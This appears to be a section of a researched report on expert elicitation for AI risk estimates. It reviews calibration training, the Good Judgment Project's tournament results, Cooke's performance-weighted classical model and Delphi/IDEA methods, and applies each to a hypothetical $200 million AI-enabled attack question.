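| Poker hands that are royal flushes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 649,740 | 65 |

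The four answers suggest that this hypothetical assessor's estimates are too high by a factor of roughly 18 (the geometric mean). Twenty such questions would show whether she overestimates consistently. These questions test how she uses small numbers, not whether she can predict events, so the exercise also needs forecasts.

The forecasts should not all depend on the same development, because events with a common cause provide little more evidence than a single trial. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that even a coherent assessor who gets no feedback on outcomes should expect to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. It suggests that efforts to train calibration "may be misplaced".

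An organiser can test whether an exercise works with fairly little effort. A randomly chosen half of the panel does the exercise first, then everyone answers the same new questions from the field, and the other half does the exercise afterwards. The organiser could compare the two halves' Brier or logarithmic scores on those questions to see whether the trained half had become more accurate, and their answers to the $200 million question to see whether its members had also moved closer together.

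## Forecasting training tested in tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to make the most accurate forecasts of world affairs. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, had thousands of volunteer forecasters and randomly chose which of them would receive training. Its results are therefore much better evidence about training than a comparison between people who chose to take a course and people who didn't.

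### Who took part and what they forecast

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. They were 36 years old on average, and 83% were men. In the first year, the organisers randomly assigned 1,593 of them to one of nine groups. A third of the groups received no training, a third received training in probability, and a third received training in thinking through scenarios. Within each third, one group worked alone, one worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, and one worked in teams of up to 25. (Other volunteers traded in prediction markets, which the paper leaves out.)

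Each question had a definite answer and a deadline. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked. In the first two years, 199 questions closed. Forecasters who answered enough questions received a fixed payment regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards showed the best Brier scores in each group.

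### What the training taught

The training took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how it changed over the four years. The first probability course had five parts: comparison classes (also called reference classes), historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases such as overconfidence. Averaging meant combining estimates from sources such as polls, models and expert panels. The scenario course told forecasters to imagine several futures, question their assumptions, consider the best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100%.

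The organisers merged the two courses in the second year. By the third year, they had a list of ten principles, the last four about politics. The right-hand column applies each principle to the $200 million question.

| Principle | Possible use by an AI risk assessor |
|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Start from how often criminal attacks cost $200 million |
| Hunt for the right information | Look for investigators' reports on criminals' use of AI |
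| Adjust and update forecasts | Revise the estimate when a more capable model comes out |
| Mathematical and statistical models | Convert an annual rate into the chance of at least one attack |
| Post-mortem analysis | Work out why last year's estimate was wrong |
| Select the right questions | Spend most time where effort could improve the estimate |
| Know the power players | Ask which criminal groups could attempt such an attack |
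| Norms and protocols | Check how companies and police usually respond |
| Other perspectives | Ask someone who disagrees to explain why |
| Wildcards | Allow for a surprise, such as a flaw in widely used software |

The courses also explained the difference between calibration and discrimination and included questions to check that people had understood.

### Four years of results

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained forecasters who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year. The tournament used Brier's original formula, in which lower scores are better. On yes-or-no questions, this formula gives twice the score of the commonly used version, so the scores below are half the published ones.

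| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability course | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 1, scenario course | 0.21 | 0.19 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

The gains were modest, with the typical error (the square root of the Brier score) falling from 46 percentage points to 44 in the first year. But the training required few resources, and trained forecasters were still more accurate than untrained ones at the end of each tournament year, about nine months later. Experience alone seems to have helped less. Untrained people who returned for a second or third year were no more accurate than untrained newcomers, even though they had seen their own scores for months.

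In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which principles they had used when explaining a forecast. Explanations that cited comparison classes were associated with the most accurate forecasts, but forecasters cited them in only 580 of 6,714 explanations. They ticked "hunt for the right information" five times as often. Two principles, post-mortems and other perspectives, were associated with significantly worse forecasts. For post-mortems, this is probably because people write them after a mistake. The political principles as a group had no clear relationship with accuracy. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so better forecasters may have been more inclined to look up base rates.

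The forecasters were already well calibrated. Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found overconfidence of only about 3%, which training and teamwork together reduced to 1%. But Mellers and colleagues report that when forecasters gave an outcome a 100% chance soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

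### Where superforecasters came from

After the first year, the organisers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. These teams beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters* (2015) reports that for two years in a row the superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back towards the average, as it should have if luck had produced their first-year scores.

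Superforecasters' results do not show how much of their success came from talent. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They also answered more questions, knew they had earned a special title, and worked with other excellent forecasters. Training played a limited part, since the organisers chose equal numbers of people from each group, including the untrained ones.

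### Less noise, but the same bias

To find out how training improves accuracy, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separated three ways one forecaster can be better than another. They illustrate these with two tosses of a fair coin. A forecaster who knows only that the coin is fair should give two heads a probability of 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her forecasts then vary with the outcome, which is information. If she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first, she will also say 50% or 0%, but this variation has nothing to do with the outcome and is noise. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%, which is bias.

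For real events, the model adds up all the evidence, known and unknown, into a single quantity Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's reading of that evidence is Z. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Z* has a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the forecaster sees everything that matters. In the model, forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, so they do not correct for them.

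Satopää and colleagues applied this to 191 questions, using each person's latest forecast 30 days before the question resolved. A "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. For people working alone, they estimated:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Training reduced noise by almost a quarter but barely changed bias or information, which is surprising because the organisers had designed it to reduce biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that people learned to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently, for example by noticing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Their model also counts general overconfidence as noise, so part of the reduction may be the loss of confidence that calibration exercises are known to produce. But Mellers and colleagues report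 that training also improved discrimination, which a uniform loss of confidence would not do.

Less noise in this sense probably means less spread, but not always. If every forecaster believes the same misleading news report, their shared error counts as noise but creates no disagreement. If each person's noise is independent and nothing else makes their readings differ, the fall from 0.91 to 0.70 would narrow the standard deviation of those readings by 12%. On the $200 million question, the same narrowing would move two assessors who say 0.1% and 10% to about 0.14% and 8%, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of 57, down from 100. Even this is an extrapolation, since few tournament questions were about events this unlikely.

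The bias that training left almost unchanged may matter more. The estimates imply that untrained forecasters gave changes an average probability of about 38% and trained ones about 37%, but only about 19% of the changes happened. Someone who answered 19% to every question would have scored about 0.15, better than the average member of either group. Nobody knew that figure in advance, but the comparison shows how much the lesson about base rates could still have improved forecasts. Satopää and colleagues suggest that bias is harder to remove because finding a reference class and its base rate takes skill and effort.

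### Other explanations for the gains

Trained forecasters may have done better because they updated more often. They made about as many forecasts as untrained people but spread them over fewer questions. In the third year, they made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained people. The tournament averaged scores over every day a question was open, so anyone who kept up with the news had an advantage. Chang and colleagues found that updating accounted for a significant part of the training effect in the first and third years but not in the other two. In the first year, it accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Mellers and colleagues also found that training still predicted accuracy after they allowed for how often people updated and when they first answered. An assessor who gives a single estimate before a model's release would get no benefit from learning to update.

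Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, raise a broader objection. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, so a good score could reflect those choices as well as ability. When Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model of ability that controlled for such factors, their conclusions about teams and training differed from the original paper's.

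Timing made a large difference to scores. In the first year, the average Brier score of untrained people working alone was 30% better in a question's last week than in its first, a gain about three times as large as the effect of training. Mellers and colleagues had tried to account for the choice of questions by comparing each score with others on the same question. They also compared forecasts made at the same stage, and this too favoured training. In the first week of a question, trained people working alone scored 9% better in both years. But in the second year, only the advantage in the middle weeks was statistically clear across all groups. Mellers has since set out a plan to investigate the dispute jointly with the critics, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*.

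The requirement to forecast on more than 30 questions may have removed many more people from the comparison than dropout did, which was only 7% in the first year and 3% in the second. The nine groups averaged 177 people, but the first-year analysis of people working alone includes 152 untrained people, 119 who took the probability course and 113 who took the scenario course. If the groups began at similar sizes, the requirement excluded about one in seven untrained people and a third of the trained ones. The trained people who remained could have been unusually diligent. People below the threshold also received no invitation to return, so this problem could carry over into later years.

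Newcomers in later years were not affected by the carry-over, but they were still subject to the requirement. Trained newcomers scored better than untrained ones by 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth years. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, partly because the groups had only 44 to 119 people, but all three favour training.

The experiment also had no placebo, such as an hour-long course on an unrelated subject, so training might have worked partly by making people take the task more seriously. People working alone gained about equally from the two first-year courses, even though the courses taught fairly different things. Across all the groups, however, Mellers and colleagues found the probability course more effective, which suggests that the content mattered.

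### Officials, analysts and language models

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that the tournament's volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. AI risk assessors are more likely than those volunteers to be specialists. Specialists may already know the relevant base rates and so have less to learn, or they may be more attached to their own theories.

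*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). The officials were especially prone to false positives, much as the tournament's forecasters overestimated change. Two minutes of training, in which officials saw data on how overconfident people tend to be, significantly improved their performance.

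As with feedback in the laboratory, the officials may have just learned to be less sure of everything. The same warning could worsen the estimates of people who are already cautious. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, but were somewhat underconfident. Professional training also doesn't always help. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami found that analysts who had just learned a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not.

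Forecasters can also get help from language models. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) had 991 people make forecasts, some with a capable language model as an assistant and some with a weaker one that gave no predictions. The capable assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter. One was told to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates, but both helped about equally in the main analysis. The benefit may therefore have come more from the model's knowledge than from good forecasting advice. The experiment did not test whether people forecast better afterwards without the assistant. If everyone on a panel consulted the same model, their estimates could also converge on that model's errors.

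### How tournament questions differ from harm estimates

The tournament mostly tested probabilities far above those of rare harms. Changes happened about 19% of the time, so forecasters could do well without learning to tell 1% from 0.1%. The competition may also have encouraged them to understate small risks. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters' estimates became too low in the last ten days or so before a question resolved, and suggest that some were trying to come first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% will beat an honest rival on 95% of such questions. The penalty on the other 5% makes their score worse on average, but a lucky forecaster could still finish first in a single season. Ranking AI risk assessors by Brier score would create the same incentive.

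Most tournament questions also closed within a few months, and news arrived while they were open. The $200 million question runs for a year, and an assessor advising on a release must answer at the start, before anyone knows how criminals will use the model. The closest equivalent in the tournament is a forecast made in a question's first week, when scores were worst.

Feedback may be the most important difference. Both trained and untrained forecasters could see their Brier scores, and around a hundred questions closed each year. The experiment therefore measured how much an hour of training adds for people who regularly learn whether they were right. A panel that takes the same course but estimates only rare harms would have almost no outcomes to show whether it was applying the lessons correctly.

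## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

As an alternative to training experts, an organiser can test them on questions with known answers and give the more accurate ones more influence over the panel's estimate. The Good Judgment Project did this crudely when it selected its superforecasters. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, point out that this in effect gave the other 98% of participants a weight of zero. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, began publishing a more systematic method in the late 1980s, which he calls the classical model. It treats each expert as a hypothesis to test against data.

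### How the classical model works

The model uses quantities rather than yes-or-no events, so an organiser has to rephrase the $200 million question. One version asks how much damage the costliest attack of the next 12 months will cause, counting only attacks in which criminals use a general-purpose AI model. An expert's answer then implies a probability that the damage reaches $200 million. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the method, which goes like this:

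1. The organiser collects test questions from the experts' own field, often about ten. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser knows them or soon will.
2. For every question, including the ones the panel was convened to answer, each expert gives three values. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These are the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.
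3. The three values create four ranges. The organiser counts how many true answers fall in each and converts the counts into a score for statistical accuracy.
4. A separate information score rewards experts for being specific.
5. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight. The others get a weight proportional to their accuracy score times their information score.
6. The organiser uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

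### One expert's score

If an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are right, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the four ranges they define. With ten test questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Suppose an expert's actual counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Only four of the ten true answers fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles, where nine were expected.

Write N for the number of questions, s for the share of true answers in a range and p for the share expected there. The test statistic is

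2N × Σ s ln(s/p) = 20 × [2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)] = 15.0

The statistic is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. The accuracy score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large, which the organiser looks up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here it is about 0.002, so a perfectly calibrated expert would do this poorly in only about one test in 550. (The chi-square distribution is an approximation when there are few questions. An exact calculation gives about one in 690.) The score is not the probability that the expert is well calibrated, which also depends on how common well-calibrated experts are.

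| True answers in the four ranges | Inside the 90% range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.001 |

The top row shows the best possible result with ten questions. The expert in the bottom row has the lowest score even though every true answer was inside the 90% range, because every one was also above the expert's middle value. Counting only how many answers fell inside the range would not reveal this bias.

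### From scores to a combined estimate

The information score compares an expert's distribution with an even spread over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers. The score is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability of each of the expert's four intervals and r is the share of the full range that the interval covers. For sums of money, the analyst normally measures the range on a logarithmic scale.

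Suppose expert A's three values for the costliest attack are $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and expert B's are $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. Adding the usual 10% margin at each end gives a full range from about $500,000 to $2 billion. Both experts have an information score of 0.31. An expert who gave $5 million, $10 million and $20 million on the same scale would score 1.3, about four times as much. Accuracy scores within a panel often differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so they largely determine the weights.

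A's answers imply a 36% chance of at least $200 million in damage, and B's imply 4%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 20%. If A's accuracy score is 0.10 and B's is 0.83, B gets 89% of the weight and the combined estimate falls to 7%. If the scores are swapped, the estimate rises to 33%. These scores come from the third and first rows of the table, which differ by only two answers out of ten.

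The cut-off can make the difference even larger. A computer tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions. This often removes experts with good scores. Cooke says these experts have not been "rejected", because the remaining experts already cover what they would add. In the example, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.83 would leave only one expert.

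Estimates of the most extreme losses depend heavily on the analyst's choice of margin, because the experts' three values contain no information about how the last 5% of probability is distributed. With a 10% margin, B's answers imply no chance of a loss above $2 billion, but with a 20% margin they imply a chance of about 0.9%.

### The record in other fields

Most experts do badly on the test questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, with 516 experts in fields such as volcanology, public health and airport safety. Only 133 experts (26%) had an accuracy score above 0.05, the conventional threshold in statistics. We would expect about the same pass rate from experts who each answered ten questions and whose 90% ranges contained the truth only half the time. Most panels still had one or two members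 who passed.

Organisers can compare performance weights with equal weights by scoring each combination, again as accuracy times information. The comparison favours performance weights if it uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. In such "in-sample" comparisons, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights scored higher in 32 of 33 studies, with scores about 3.4 times as high on average. The gain varied widely in joint European and American studies of nuclear accidents. For the spread of a radioactive cloud, the score rose from 0.13 with equal weights to 0.98 with performance weights, and for particles settling on the ground in dry weather it rose from 0.001 to 0.70. For the movement of radioactive material through soil, both combinations scored about 0.0001.

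In a fairer, out-of-sample comparison, the analyst sets the weights using some of the questions and judges the result on the others. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for the test, and the analyst averages the results over all of them. A ratio above 1 in the last column below favours performance weights.

| Panel's subject | Experts | Test questions | Equal weights, in-sample | Performance weights, in-sample | Ratio, out-of-sample |
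|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei volcanoes | 14 | 16 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Tristan da Cunha volcano | 18 | 17 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 2.57 |
| Icelandic eruptions | 14 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Public health tracking | 20 | 10 | 0.29 | 1.66 | 1.31 |
| Tobacco control grants | 7 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 1.78 |
| Surgical procedures | 8 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Doses of bioterror agents | 12 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2.01 |
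| Terrorism | 7 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.33 |

Performance weights won all eight of these comparisons in-sample but only five out-of-sample. Across all 33 studies they won 26 out-of-sample, and their average advantage shrank to a factor of 1.4. In the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues report 42 wins in 49 studies and an average factor of 1.6. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be less than one in five million.

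However, the advantage of performance weights comes from narrower distributions. Out of sample, their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but their information score was about twice as high. In the combined score, doubling the information fully offsets halving the accuracy. That trade-off may be reasonable for planning a vaccination budget, but someone deciding whether to release an AI model may care more about whether the distribution includes the worst losses.

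Performance weights also tend to produce better single guesses. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of splitting the test questions in 62 studies. According to Colson and Cooke, the median of the performance-weighted distribution was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. These predictions reuse the same few dozen panels, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

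### Whether the gains are real

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question, and how well it performs out of sample. The method is mathematically guaranteed to reward honesty only in the long run, and only across an expert's answers as a whole. Since the accuracy score depends only on counts, someone who knows nothing could give absurdly low values for one question, absurdly high values for another and suitably lopsided ranges for the other eight, and so get the perfect counts of 1, 4, 4, 1. An organiser would probably notice this, but milder versions would be harder to spot.

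Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue Clemen raised. Clemen had removed one test question at a time, reset the weights using the rest, and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and half of ten tosses land heads. Each expert deserves half the weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast rises to 68% heads, and the test then scores it against the missing tail. The bias is real, but the example also supports Clemen's concern, since removing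 a single toss made the weights of two equally good experts so unequal.

The weights in real panels can be even less stable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received all the weight with some sets and none with others. Cooke and colleagues accept that tests of this kind support the method in general but not the weights of a particular panel.

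The number of questions used to set the weights also matters. When Colson and Cooke set them using only 20% of each study's questions, performance weights won in 19 of 33 studies, little better than chance, compared with 26 when they used 80%. Ten questions are too few, as they are in a calibration exercise. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, with the misses split evenly above and below, would still score above 0.05 for accuracy on about 70% of ten-question tests.

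Cooke and colleagues also argue that experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such studies. They conclude that equal weighting is statistically untenable. That doesn't quite follow, because an organiser can believe that some experts are better and still prefer equal weights if the test is too short to show which ones.

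In the journal *Risk Analysis*, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe criticised giving experts unequal weights. A reply in the same journal, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that they had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experimental evidence could settle the dispute. Existing comparisons mostly reuse test questions, because the quantities that panels are asked to estimate rarely become known.

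### Test questions for AI-enabled harms

Good test questions have answers that experts can reason about but can't look up. Cooke and colleagues suggest imagining the experiment that would answer the real question, then looking for similar measurements that somebody has made but not published. AI developers and independent evaluators have many such measurements. Jackson and colleagues discuss several kinds of data that could help check AI risk models, and each could supply test questions.

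| Source | Possible test question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | What share of the tasks in a new hacking test did a given model complete? | Measures what a model can do, not what criminals do with it |
| Incident counts | How many ransomware complaints will the FBI report for this year? | Depends on what victims report, and rarely shows whether AI was involved |
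| Uplift trials | What share of beginners with a model's help completed a given task? | Trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them |
| Developers' usage logs | How many accounts did a developer close for cybercrime last quarter? | Depends on how hard the developer looked |

Evaluation results are probably the easiest to collect in quantity. An evaluator could hold back the results of a new test for a week while the panel answers, as long as nobody on the panel works for the developer. But an expert could predict test results very well and know little about criminals, so the questions for the $200 million estimate should also cover incidents and losses. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources often disagree about the damage from an attack, so the organiser should specify in advance which source will decide the answer.

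Test questions can be difficult to answer well. In the biology uplift trial, only 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, which is outside a 90% range of 10% to 45% that would have seemed sensible beforehand. One trial can supply several questions, such as the success rate for each task with and without AI, but the accuracy score assumes that misses are independent. An expert who overestimates beginners is likely to miss several of these questions at once, so ten questions from ten sources would be a better test than ten from one trial.

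Test questions like these check an expert's 5% and 95% values, not probabilities of 0.1%. Even a high score gives little direct evidence of how well the expert estimates the likelihood of the rarest harms. Using it for those harms assumes that any skill shown on the test questions carries over.

The work involved may also put organisers off. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on the test questions often takes longer than writing them, and that the hardest part is finding analysts who understand the statistics well enough to explain them.

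Jackson and colleagues discuss specialists, superforecasters and language models as sources of estimates, but name no AI risk study that has weighted its experts by their answers to test questions. The closest precedents in Colson and Cooke's collection are the panels on terrorism and bioterror agents. Language models would be the quickest experts to test, since they can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but the answers would have to be unpublished to ensure that a model had not seen them in training.

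The method would have suited SaferAI's Cybench workshop. SaferAI could have asked the experts how models had performed in unpublished tests on realistic company networks, and their answers might have shown which of the two discussion groups to trust.

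## Structured discussion and the combining of estimates

Good test questions take a long time to write, and panels on AI risk have mostly not used them. Their organisers usually have the experts compare reasons and revise their estimates, then combine the revised estimates into one number. Both steps can greatly change the result. Discussion can bring experts into agreement without making them more accurate, and one defensible formula can combine a pair of estimates into 10% while another gives 1.7%.

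### The Delphi method and its relatives

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s so that experts could learn from one another without deferring to the most senior or talkative person. The experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers (and usually the reasons for them), and answer again. An organiser can repeat this for several rounds.

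In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so the trial showed only that the method can produce agreement.

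*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) distinguishes "mathematical aggregation", in which a formula combines experts' separate answers, from "behavioural aggregation", in which experts discuss the question until they agree on an answer. In the Sheffield method, a facilitator guides the group's discussion towards a single distribution. In one variant, according to *Had enough of experts?* (2024), participants place chips in bins that each represent a range of values, and the height of each pile shows how likely they think that range is.

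The IDEA protocol uses both discussion and a formula. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) classes it as a hybrid. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and gives a first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names and asks for reasons, evidence and different readings of the question. Nobody has to agree.
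3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates, with equal weights or with weights based on test questions.

Murray and colleagues use IDEA to obtain the numbers for SaferAI's risk models. The last step of IDEA is to combine the experts' estimates. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the usual formulas for doing this treat the estimates as independent. That assumption is implausible when the experts have just discussed their answers and tried to persuade one another.

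### Four questions instead of one

To estimate a quantity under IDEA, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. Experts give the limits first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

The last question is unusual because most methods fix the confidence level in advance and ask for, say, an 80% range. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) let experts choose their own limits and then rate their confidence. Across three studies with 79 health experts and ecologists, ranges adjusted to 80% confidence contained the truth 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier research, and two of the studies suggested that asking them to rate their confidence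 was part of the reason.

The organiser has to convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them. Suppose an expert thinks that between 20 and 150 criminal groups will use a general-purpose model against large companies next year, with a best guess of 50 and 70% confidence. To get a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 0.9/0.7:

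lower limit = 50 − (50 − 20) × 0.9/0.7 = 11

upper limit = 50 + (150 − 50) × 0.9/0.7 = 179

This is only a convention, and it can produce impossible values. If the expert's lowest value had been 10 and her confidence 60%, the new lower limit would be −10 groups.

The fourth question also makes less sense for a probability. An expert can be 70% sure that the number of groups lies in some range, and somebody might eventually count them. But nobody can observe the "true" probability of the $200 million attack, so it is unclear what being 70% sure of a range for it would mean. For probabilities, the usual advice is to ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates.

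### Accuracy or only agreement

Reviewers of the Delphi literature mostly report gains in accuracy. Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate answers, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Compared with ordinary face-to-face groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. However, many of these studies used students answering almanac questions, and the counts don't measure how large the gains were.

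In the best-known test of IDEA, *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people in eight groups to estimate 14 quantities concerning the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the answers against later measurements. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' estimates. Both individual and group answers improved after discussion and a second estimate, partly because people discovered that they had read the questions differently. But every group discussed the questions before estimating again, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them twice.

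Showing people one another's estimates without discussion can do more harm than good. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students answer factual questions several times. When students saw the others' estimates, their answers converged and they became more confident, but their collective answer did not become more accurate.

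Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that discussion can make combined estimates more accurate. For *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, they asked 5,180 people at a live event to answer general knowledge questions alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

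A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that discussion helps when the least accurate people change their estimates the most. The group's answer moves towards the truth if people who are guessing follow those who know the subject, but towards a mistake if they follow people who are only stubborn. The height of a building is a fact that knowledgeable people can get right, whereas it is much harder to tell who knows more about the $200 million question.

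The experiment with small groups also suggests splitting a panel into several groups that don't talk to each other, as SaferAI did in its Cybench workshop. This simple precaution keeps any disagreement between the groups visible.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied the Delphi method to 24 kinds of AI risk. The organisers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. They also rated which groups and industries were most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting.

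A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. With no new precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, it was 21%, falling to 12% with pragmatic precautions. The organisers deliberately kept their description of these precautions short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

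Assessors can't use these figures to answer the $200 million question. A $200 million loss would count as "severe", a level that covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion, and the category combines criminals' use of chatbots with governments' autonomous weapons.

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and one another's anonymous comments. The study does not report how far the ratings then moved, so it gives no direct evidence that the process reduced disagreement, though someone could presumably check this using the organisers' published data. The survey also filled in each expert's previous answers, which saved time, but an unchanged rating may therefore reflect either a considered opinion or an answer left in place without further thought. An AI-generated summary appeared above the comments, and its wording might also have influenced some ratings.

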